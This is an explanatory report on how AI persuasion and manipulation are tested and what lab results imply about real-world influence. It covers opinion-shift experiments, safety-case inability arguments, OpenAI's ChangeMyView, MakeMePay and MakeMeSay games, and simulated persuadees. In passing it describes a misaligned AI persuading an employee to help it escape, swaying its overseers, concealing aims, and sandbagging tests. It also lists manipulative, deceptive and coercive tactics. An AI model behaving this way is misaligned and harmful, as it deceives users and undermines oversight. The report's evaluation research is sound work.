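# What laboratory persuasion tests show about AI influence in the real world

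## What persuasion tests measure and why they are used

An AI persuasion test measures how much an AI system can change what people believe or do. AI developers, government institutes and university researchers run these tests. Most of them study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a typical persuasion test on people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with a partner for a text chat. Some chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for the policy, while others chatted with an AI system about a neutral, non-political subject. The researchers did not tell anyone whether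 their partner was human. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or longer. After the chat, participants rated the same statement again. The researchers measured persuasion by how much higher the average rating was after a persuasive chat than after a neutral one.

The persuadee is the person whom the AI or human persuader tries to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded where each persuadee marked a scale minutes after a conversation about public policy. Governments and companies pay for such tests because they fear much more serious harms, including covert campaigns that sway elections, fraud, and chatbots that talk a user into self-harm over weeks or months. Anyone who reads a persuasion score has to decide how much it reveals about the risk of these harms.

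### Why researchers test a stand-in

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, gives two reasons why her team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, studies this ability. The first is that reports already link AI systems to suicides, fraud and conspiracy beliefs, but researchers understand the causal links poorly. The second is that influence over people is a step in other feared events. For example, a system that escaped its developer's control might do so partly by persuading an employee to help. Developers can also use a weak score to support an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attributes the company's past confidence about safety in the areas it tracks to its models' "own limitations".

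Researchers cannot test harmful persuasion directly by letting a model try to ruin someone, because inducing real harm in human subjects is indefensible, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes. They instead use proxy tests, which are safe, measurable tasks that take the place of the harmful activity. In the paper's nine studies, Google DeepMind researchers looked for small and ostensible harms, such as whether a participant would give up part of a bonus for a trial of a dietary supplement that did not exist.

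Biosecurity researchers have the same problem. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they often measure how much an AI system helps with similar but harmless work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Growing a harmless microbe plainly requires many of the same laboratory skills as growing a dangerous one, but it is much less clear that changing a stranger's view of a government policy requires the same abilities as cheating them out of their savings.

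### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The usual terms come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), and Akbulut and colleagues adopted them for Google DeepMind's tests in 2026. Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, provided that the person could, at least in theory, resist it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, and deception is a form of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it leaves the person no real choice. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern an AI system instructed to sell a savings fund.

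| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | The system compares the fees of two funds accurately |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision | The system plays on the user's guilt about their children until they stop comparing fees |
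| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | The system invents the fund's past returns |
| Coercion | Applies "irresistible incentives", such as a serious threat | The system threatens to send the user's private messages to their employer |

As the guilt example shows, a system can manipulate someone without lying. Under the definition, manipulation also need not leave the person worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even if the resulting choice turns out well, because it fails to respect their capacity to decide. Honest argument can also lead to harm. For example, someone might follow good advice about a nutritious meal and serve it to a child with an allergy that nobody mentioned. European Union lawmakers have put more weight on the outcome. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article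 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal and exploitative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. A before-and-after rating cannot separate the two influences because it records only the size of the change. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics separately from changes of mind, and they call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy even though their study is about manipulation.

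Other testers define persuasion differently, so two institutions can both report on "persuasion" and mean rather different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats a significant shift of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", without separating the two, so a high score there is not evidence that a model used underhand methods. Gausen's team treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities and adds a third, relationship-seeking, in which a model encourages the user to treat it as a social partner.

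*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system could come to manipulate people without any designer intending it, for example because its training rewarded holding users' attention. Most persuasion tests don't test for this, because the researchers tell the model which view to promote and then measure how well it does so.

### The families of test

Researchers go about the measurement in five main ways.

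- In argument ratings, people read a message and score how persuasive it seems to them. OpenAI relied mainly on ratings of this kind when it assessed the political persuasiveness of its o1 model, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.
- In simulated conversations, the model under test tries to persuade a second model that plays the persuadee. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used simulation to study how readily models attempt persuasion on harmful topics in the first place.
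- In opinion-shift experiments, human persuadees state a view before and after contact with the AI system, as in the policy chats above.
- Tests of action ask for something more than a rating, such as a signature on a petition or a share of the participant's own bonus for a charity.
- Field observation covers people outside any experiment, chiefly through the logs of conversations that users have with a model after its release.

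Gausen reports that automated tests are the most common because developers can repeat them regularly. Her team still regards experiments on people as the gold standard for measuring effects. An argument that looks strong may have no effect on a reader who has heard it before, and its effect also depends on who the reader is and what they already thought.

### How to read a result

Suppose 400 people rate, from 0 to 100, a plan to close their town's high street to cars. A computer then randomly assigns 200 of them to a treatment group, which spends ten minutes chatting with an AI system that argues for the plan. The other 200 chat with the same system about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. Afterwards the treatment group averages 58 and the gardening group 52.

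The coin toss is a form of random assignment, so before the chats the groups differ only by chance in anything that might affect the second rating, including traits nobody thought to measure. If people had picked their own chat, the treatment group might have included more people who enjoy arguing or were already wavering.

The gardening chat is an active control: a similar experience without the persuasion. Its two-point rise matters. People may reconsider a question merely because someone asks it twice, or they may guess what the researchers hope to see. Subtracting the control group's result removes such influences, so far as both groups share them, and leaves the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to the treatment and people randomly assigned to the control:

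average treatment effect = 58 − 52 = 6 percentage points

A researcher who looked only at the treatment group would have claimed eight.

Percentage points (pp) are the unit for differences between percentages. If support for the closure plan rises from 40% to 46% of residents, it has risen by 6 pp, or by 15% of its former level. Persuasion researchers also use percentage points for shifts on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. A 6 pp effect on that scale could come entirely from existing supporters who now favor the plan more strongly, so it does not necessarily mean that six more people in every hundred support it.

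The 6 pp estimate is uncertain because of chance. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 pp. Researchers calculate such intervals with a method that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Ten times as many participants would narrow the interval to roughly 4.5 to 7.5 pp, which is one reason the larger studies recruit thousands. Like most researchers in the field, Chen and colleagues also adjust for what people reported before the treatment, because much of the spread in final ratings reflects where people started.

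The size of an effect depends on the control as much as on the AI system. If the 200 people in the second group had read a set of cards in favour of closure and had moved to 55, the measured effect of the same chat with the same system would have been 3 pp. This matters when comparing results from different laboratories. Hackenburg and colleagues compare persuasion with a neutral chat, which measures the effect of a persuasive conversation as a whole. Akbulut and colleagues compare it with one-sided information cards, which measures what the conversation adds to reading a slanted case.

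Random assignment makes the comparison between groups in a study valid, but it does not make the study realistic. Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions resemble those in which the behaviour of interest occurs, and it is low in the high-street example. The participants were paid to sit through ten minutes of argument, whereas residents who received an unrequested message from a campaign's chatbot could close it. If one in 20 residents stayed for the whole chat and responded as the paid participants did, while the rest were unaffected, the average effect across everyone the campaign contacted would be 6 × 0.05, or 0.3 percentage points.

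### Too high or too low

Researchers disagree about whether laboratory tests overstate or understate AI's influence in the real world. Chen and colleagues argue that experiments can greatly overstate the threat because they guarantee that participants see the message, whereas political campaigns must spend heavily to reach people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, doubt that people would keep up long and demanding political discussions outside a survey. Their own participants, however, stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could leave after two and still be paid. A rating taken minutes after a chat may also capture a change that soon fades. On the other hand, the tests could understate influence because most involve a single conversation with a stranger, on a subject chosen so that a change of mind does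 little harm. Gausen argues that influence accumulates over repeated contact, and El-Sayed and colleagues expect long interactions to allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, suggests that people may be more susceptible where deeply held personal beliefs are at stake, a setting that the company is still working out how to test ethically. FAR.AI, a research organisation, warns in its article *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that even a low success rate could do serious harm on the gravest topics.

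Both camps can be right because they have different harms in mind. The objection about attention applies mostly to attempts to sway a whole electorate through brief contacts that few people asked for. It applies much less to a companion chatbot whose user returns every evening, where a test based on one short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot is most likely to underestimate the influence.

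## Stating the claim that a test is meant to support

A claim about risk has to include more than the fact that a model is persuasive, because good doctors and honest campaigners are persuasive too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did, but it calls persuasion a legitimate part of democratic debate and says the danger arises under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people. A laboratory score does not show whether those conditions hold.

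Some testers infer danger to society directly from a test score. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% for six models in an attitude-reversal experiment, and it associates high success rates with substantial risks of manipulation across society. In the July 2025 edition, the testers set up attitude reversal as a conversation between two language models, an "influencer" and a "voter". It takes several steps to get from evidence that one model can persuade another to the conclusion that AI could change an electorate, and each step needs its own evidence.

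*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to spell out such a claim for cyberattacks. Each scenario combines a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In one, an AI system helps someone without technical security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. A claim about persuasion likewise needs to specify who uses the model, on whom, and for what purpose.

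### Four claims about influence

People cite persuasion tests in support of at least four claims:

- Someone could use the model to shift opinion across a whole population.
- Someone could use it to mobilise people who already agree, for example by getting sympathisers to donate or vote.
- Someone could use it to defraud or control chosen individuals.
- A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could sway the people who make decisions about it.

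There is evidence that shifting opinion and mobilising sympathisers are different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions. The models changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, and changed behaviour mainly among people who had. A test that recorded only opinions would therefore tend to miss a system that was good at getting supporters to act.

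Fraud does not depend on public opinion. A fraudster can choose promising victims and profit from deceiving only a handful of them. A misaligned AI system might need to influence even fewer people, perhaps only one at the right moment, although those people might know they were dealing with an AI and have reason to be careful.

Regulators partly recognise these differences. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. A system that sways its own overseers belongs at least partly under loss of control. But a definition of harmful manipulation quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) groups together "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Tests in which paid strangers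 chat with an AI about policy provide much better evidence about large populations than about high-stakes decision-makers.

### The inability argument

After choosing a claim, a developer can try to show that its model is too weak to make the claim true. This inability argument is one part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

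Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate three kinds of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe even in an unlocked room because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, it is safe because the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, it is safe because the robber never steals.

The general form of the argument, as Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues develop it, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

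1. The harm requires capability C.
2. Test T is no harder than C, so any system with C could pass T.
3. The testers made the model try its best at T.
4. The model failed T.
5. Therefore the model lacks C and cannot cause the harm.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. Clymer and colleagues add two conditions for the conclusion to still hold after the test. The model must not gain the capability after release, whether by learning or because someone modifies it. The red team, who look for ways to cause harm with the model, must be roughly as inventive as its real users.

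### Whether the chat is easier than the real task

Premise 2 is hardest to defend for persuasion tests. It is easier to defend in cybersecurity, where Goemans and colleagues propose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. This proxy shares steps with the real task and leaves out some of its difficulties, so someone who cannot find a flaw planted in a practice system will probably struggle to find one in a power station's software.

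No one knows whether persuading a stranger in a ten-minute chat is easier or harder than exerting the kind of influence that people fear. It may be harder, because the model has no time to build trust and can use only words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI agents could also order presents for their targets or blackmail them.

But persuasion may also be easier in the chat. Participants are paid to attend, usually hear only one side, and lose nothing by moving a slider towards a mistaken view. Outside the laboratory, as the same report points out, mistakes have more serious consequences and competing views may limit the influence of any one source. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) leaves open how far its results apply in more complex settings, even though its experiment paid participants to make the stakes more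 realistic.

Persuading someone in a laboratory chat is probably easier than persuading people through a mass campaign, but harder than persuading the user of a companion chatbot. A weak laboratory result would therefore be more reassuring about mass campaigns than about companion chatbots.

The petition experiments give another reason to doubt Premise 2, which assumes that tasks can be ranked by difficulty, so that failure on an easier task rules out success on a harder one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared different combinations of models and prompts, and found no correlation between how much each combination changed attitudes and how much it increased petition signing. In their second study, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. If attitude change and mobilisation depend on different skills, a model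 could fail a test of one and still succeed at the other.

Premises 1 and 4 also raise difficulties. Mass influence may not require unusual skill, because a model that argues no better than an average volunteer could hold a million conversations at once. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their cyber template, which compares levels of skill but does not yet account for attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent. It is unclear, too, what "failing" a persuasion test means. Capturing a flag in a cyber test is a yes-or-no result, but a shift of 6 percentage points is neither a pass nor a fail until someone decides how large a shift matters, which developers' thresholds are meant to specify.

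### Making the model try its best

Premise 3 depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the full extent of its ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the capability a motivated bad actor could bring out with comparable effort. Three kinds of elicitation work matter most for persuasion.

Prompting is the easiest way to draw out a model's persuasive ability. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from earlier experiments with human canvassers. They told it to use simple language, listen actively, build rapport and anticipate objections, and they read transcripts from four pilot studies to check that it did. The same model might have scored lower with a one-line instruction to "be persuasive".

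Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, takes more effort. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from demonstrations of success, the gold standard for inability arguments, but they warn that it can miss ways of succeeding that the demonstrations do not contain. This is a particular problem for persuasion, because the obvious demonstrations come from skilled humans, and some models already out-persuade skilled humans. Training such a model to copy a good canvasser might not bring out its full ability.

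An alternative is to train or select for success itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried a procedure that *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes as generating several candidate replies and letting a judge model pick among them. For leading commercial models, the procedure added an average of only 0.63 percentage points across two studies, with no detectable gain in one of them. The gain was larger for open-source models. Omitting the procedure would apparently have made little difference to tests of leading models, but it could have led testers to badly underestimate how persuasive a small open model can be. The finding covers one method and one kind of task, so it does not show that leading models were near their limit.

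*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) gives a similar warning about small models. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade another language model. After training, the small model's average gains were comparable to those of some larger models, though still below those of the strongest. It also became better at persuading simulated persuadees not used in training.

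Testers must also remove refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a model that will not write a scam message may score zero on a test of fraud even if it could write one. A developer can cite the refusal as evidence of good behaviour but not of inability. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative techniques. A low rate would likewise not show that the model is unable to manipulate people. It would support an argument that the model is trustworthy, but only as long as nobody changes the model. Others can retrain a model once its developer releases its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

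Goemans and colleagues suggest that, for the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until the gains dwindle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that some further improvement will always be possible. The right amount of effort depends on which attacker the claim concerns, since a lone fraudster might only write prompts, while a government could collect data and train a specialised persuader. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, matters a great deal when the claim is about a misaligned system with aims of its own. Goemans and colleagues consider it less relevant to arguments about human misuse.

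### The chain behind mass influence

For the claim about a whole population, even a perfect measurement of persuasiveness would leave most of the calculation undone. A campaign's effect depends roughly on five factors:

people who act differently = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that persists × share that turns into action

"People reached" means everyone the campaign delivers an invitation or message to. Chen and colleagues treat reach and engagement as the "receive" step of persuasion, which comes before a person can accept or reject the message.

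The share of people who engage matters especially for chatbots, because a conversation requires the person being persuaded to reply, while a television advertisement plays whether or not the viewer wants it.

Most persuasion experiments estimate one factor, the effect per conversation, as an average treatment effect. The product is a number of people only if this effect is measured as a difference in a proportion, such as the share who support a policy, rather than as an average shift on an attitude scale.

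The share that persists is the fraction of the effect that remains when it matters, such as on polling day. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot initially raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained, or a little under 40%.

Finally, some of the people whose opinions change must act on their new opinions. Someone may come to favour lower tuition fees for immigrants but still vote as before because other issues matter more to them.

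Because the factors multiply, a campaign has no effect if any one of them is zero. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors are much easier to double than others. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on digital content in general, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. Highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If the same holds for chatbots, laboratory tests measure a factor that varies relatively little.

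The formula is only an approximation, because the factors are not independent. For example, an audience might be split equally between enthusiasts and sceptics. Of the enthusiasts, 20% would talk to the chatbot, which would raise their support by 1 percentage point because most already agree. Only 2% of the sceptics would talk to it, but their support would rise by 11 points. Multiplying the average engagement (11%) by the average effect (6 points) gives 0.66 points across the audience. Calculating each group separately gives 0.21 points, less than a third as much. The formula can also underestimate the effect, if the people who are easiest to persuade are also the keenest to talk.

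The assumption that people change their opinion before they act can also be wrong. A chatbot may move existing supporters to act without changing their opinion, and multiplying an attitude effect by the share who act would miss them. Estimating the effect of a mobilisation campaign therefore requires measuring behaviour directly instead of using those two factors.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual view that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over several. A formula for a single conversation leaves out any such accumulation. It also leaves out people who repeat the argument to friends, and opponents who respond with their own campaign.

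### What strong and weak results establish

A strong result is evidence for one link in the chain. In their comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate from a £1 study bonus. This is good evidence that the system is persuasive in conversation, and the outcome was a real action, though one with small stakes. It does not show that a campaign could get millions of people to begin the conversation, or that a donor would later give away their savings. The result rules out the argument that the model is safe because it persuades poorly, but it does not establish any of the four harms.

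A weak result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but the test may also have been harder than the real task, the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect. Clymer and colleagues note that the same problem applies to dangerous capabilities generally, since one success shows that a capability exists but a failure may mean only that it stayed hidden. Their remedy is a margin of safety, which testers can show by making the task progressively easier and finding that the model still fails. A model that could not move attentive, undecided people on an obscure question, even after thorough fine-tuning, would be unlikely to swing an election by conversation. Such a result would be weaker evidence about fraud, which may depend mainly on deception and repeated contact.

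Leading models do not fail tests of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and have to replace them as capabilities grew. Developers seem to have reached that point for short political conversations. The remaining case for reassurance about mass influence depends on the difficulty of reaching people and of changing their opinions lastingly. Chen and colleagues judged in 2025 that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaigns, chiefly because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects lasting change in public opinion to remain difficult because most people will continue to follow little political news.

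These arguments are about the setting, so a change of setting could undermine them even if the model did not improve. A campaign that builds its own chatbot has to recruit every user, whereas a company or government that controls a popular assistant already has an audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 700 million people use ChatGPT each week. Although *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* expresses doubts about mass persuasion, it counts state control over AI development among the main political dangers, because a state could build its preferred narratives into the technology.

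## Using ratings, games and simulated people as stand-ins

Many of the persuasion scores that developers have published come from tests that don't measure whether a person changes their mind. Instead, human graders judge how convincing an argument looks, one model tries to trick another in a game, or a model plays the person being persuaded. These tests are cheap because they need few or no human participants. They can replace an experiment on people only if the grader, the tricked model or the simulated person responds much as a real person would when someone tries to persuade them. Researchers have begun to check whether they do.

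### Grading arguments from Reddit

OpenAI built a rating test on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion there with their reasons, such as that guests should take their shoes off at the door, and others try to argue them out of it. A poster who has a change of mind awards the successful reply a "delta". OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the o1 model, sets out the steps:

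1. OpenAI collects old posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people wrote to them.
2. The model under test writes its own reply to each post.
3. Human graders read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. OpenAI gathers 3,000 of these scores and calculates how often a random AI reply scores higher than a random human one.

OpenAI reports this probability as a percentile. GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The *o3-mini system card* reports the same range for a near-final version of o3-mini. OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" at the 95th percentile, which none of these models reached. The *GPT-4.5 system card* no longer includes the test, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

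A score of 50 would mean the model and the human writers were equally persuasive. At 85, the model's reply is rated more persuasive than a human's in 85 of every 100 random pairings. OpenAI nevertheless called o1's arguments "similarly persuasive to human-written text", which is an odd description of such a strong preference.

The percentile doesn't show how large the gap is. Suppose human replies average 3.0 on the five-point scale and AI replies average 3.3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the AI reply scores higher in about 80% of pairings. If the standard deviation is 1, it scores higher in only about 58%, though the average gap is still 0.3. Neither the percentile nor the average gap can be converted into percentage points of opinion change.

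The score also depends on who wrote the human replies and who graded them. The writers were forum users, so a score of 85 doesn't place a model above 85% of professional campaigners. The graders were not the original posters, who never saw the AI replies. A human reply may have worked because it answered a worry specific to one poster, and a grader who doesn't share that worry has little reason to rate it highly. If that happened often, the test favoured polished, all-purpose arguments, which language models write easily.

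OpenAI also showed people two political social media messages written by different models and asked which was more persuasive. In the o1 system card, a version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. In the o3-mini system card, o1 won 53.3%. The reversal may be noise, or the version of GPT-4o may have changed between the tests, because OpenAI used the latest one in production as the benchmark. In either case, a gap of a few points on this test is weak evidence that one model is more persuasive than another.

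### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Chen and colleagues argue that the ratings behind OpenAI's "Medium" assessment of o1's persuasion risk are not evidence that anyone's attitude changed, so the assessment could be much too high or much too low. They don't apply this criticism to Anthropic's test, because its participants stated their support for a claim before and after reading an argument.

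Their objection draws on research into advertising and political campaigns, where people have long used ratings to choose between messages before paying to run them. In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether professionals judge persuasiveness better than the public does. They collected 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues and randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either some of them or none, to estimate each message's effect. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance.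 Neither experience nor expertise in an issue helped the practitioners, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

The practitioners had to predict how other people would react, which is slightly different from what OpenAI's graders did. The campaign messages may also have been hard to tell apart because their true effects were similar. Graders might do better when the gap is larger, as between a careless forum comment and a carefully argued essay.

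Research on public health messages comes closer to the rating test. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated many short messages about COVID-19, and several scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than a control message. The researchers then used the ratings to choose four messages to test on new participants. All four increased people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message.

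Some evidence is more favourable to human judgements of persuasiveness. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed survey data on fear appeals and favoured the view that finding a message effective leads a person to be persuaded by it. The paper argues that, if so, ratings of perceived effectiveness are valid indicators of persuasiveness.

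This last argument is flawed because a correlation across people doesn't establish a correlation across messages. Two hypothetical adverts that urge smokers to quit illustrate the problem. Among the viewers of each, those who rate the advert highly are the most likely to quit, perhaps because they already wanted to. Advert A averages 4.2 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and 5% of its viewers quit. Advert B averages 3.8, and 8% quit. Someone who chose between the adverts by their average ratings would choose the less effective one, even though ratings predict which viewers of each advert will quit. A developer who uses ratings to compare two models, or a model with a human writer, could make the same mistake.

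*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that positive views of a message often accompany persuasion, but improving those views does not necessarily change attitudes. A high percentile on ChangeMyView is good evidence that a model writes arguments people admire, but weak evidence of how far those arguments would change anyone's mind. Estimating mass influence also requires the effect per conversation, which a percentile cannot provide.

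### Debating experienced humans

A tougher opponent can bring a model's rating down considerably. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Its opponents were 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters read an anonymised version of each six-turn debate, picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

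The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. If the win rate counts all 500 individual verdicts, its margin of error is at least four percentage points either way, so either the model or the humans could have had a small advantage. The model generally scored higher than the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as they did on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness.

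The formats and graders differed as well as the models, so the gap between 51% here and 80 to 90% on ChangeMyView doesn't show that Llama was much worse than o1. This is why a phrase like "human-level" should come with a statement of what the model was compared with. The study is from 2026 but tested Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so it may be a poor guide to how well the best current systems debate.

Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own position on the motion before and after the debate, which OpenAI's rating test did not do. Raters tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. This is only weak evidence that ratings reflect changes of opinion, because raters who have just named a winner may shift their own position to be consistent. The link is also, again, between a person's verdict and that same person's opinion.

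### Games between models

OpenAI's two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, use no human participants. In MakeMePay, OpenAI instructs one model to play a successful con artist and tells a second, the "mark", that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. GPT-4o always plays the mark. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations for each con artist and reports how often the mark pays anything and what share of the available $100,000 the con artist collects.

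The two measures can give conflicting results. The released version of o1 obtained a payment in 27% of conversations but collected only 4% of the money. A version of o3-mini without safety training was paid in 79% of conversations and collected 9%, or about $11 per payment. GPT-4.5 was paid in 57%, which OpenAI attributes to its asking for only two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research system, without web browsing, collected the largest share of the money in that comparison, at 21%. For fraud, the amount of money taken presumably matters more than the number of payments.

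As in other tests of harmful persuasion, a model's unwillingness to persuade can lower its score in MakeMePay. Safety training reduced both the payment rate and the share of money obtained for o3-mini. It made little difference for o1, whose payment rate rose by three points and share of money fell by one point.

MakeMeSay avoids this difficulty because asking a model to play a word game doesn't break OpenAI's policies. One model, the manipulator, receives a codeword such as "crate" and must get GPT-4o to say it. The manipulator isn't allowed to say the word first. GPT-4o isn't told about the game until the end, when it tries to guess the codeword. The manipulator wins only if GPT-4o has said the word and then fails to identify it. OpenAI runs 32 rounds per codeword and reports the share that the manipulator wins.

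OpenAI found that the o1 models did roughly 20% better than GPT-4o at this game. GPT-4.5 later won 72% of its rounds. Deep research without browsing won only 24%, less than GPT-4o, although the same system had extracted the most money in MakeMePay. Either the games require different skills, or each rewards tactics that work on GPT-4o in particular. Either way, a win in one game doesn't justify calling a model generally good at manipulation.

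A model that plays these games well can evidently pursue a hidden aim through conversation, an ability relevant to fraud and to a misaligned system that conceals its purpose. But GPT-4o loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money, and it can output the word "crate" without being persuaded of anything. Finding out whether a person would have paid or become suspicious requires tests with people in GPT-4o's role.

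OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view of its tests. It said in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed and presented over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game includes.

### Replacing the persuadee with a model

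A simulated person is a more ambitious stand-in than the target in a game. Researchers assign a language model an opinion, and sometimes a personality and background, then prompt it for its opinion again after a conversation with the persuader. This method lets them run thousands of conversations overnight.

Early checks on these simulations were often superficial. For *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators looked at 50 pairs of conversations, one with a human and one with a simulated user. They labelled 48% "human" and 32% "simulator", and could not decide on the rest. But a simulated user can sound human without changing its mind as a human would. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tested whether simulated persuadees were persuaded more by personas similar to their own, as people are thought to be. The least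 similar pairs did produce the least persuasion. However, a model could reproduce this well-known pattern and still be badly wrong about the size of any particular change.

A better test compares the simulated persuadee with a real person who read the same argument. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using replies from ChangeMyView, where the original posters had awarded a "delta" to replies that changed their minds. In each of the study's 3,016 pairs, both replies answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

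Since half the replies had succeeded, a coin toss would match the real posters 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them about 59% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54%. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

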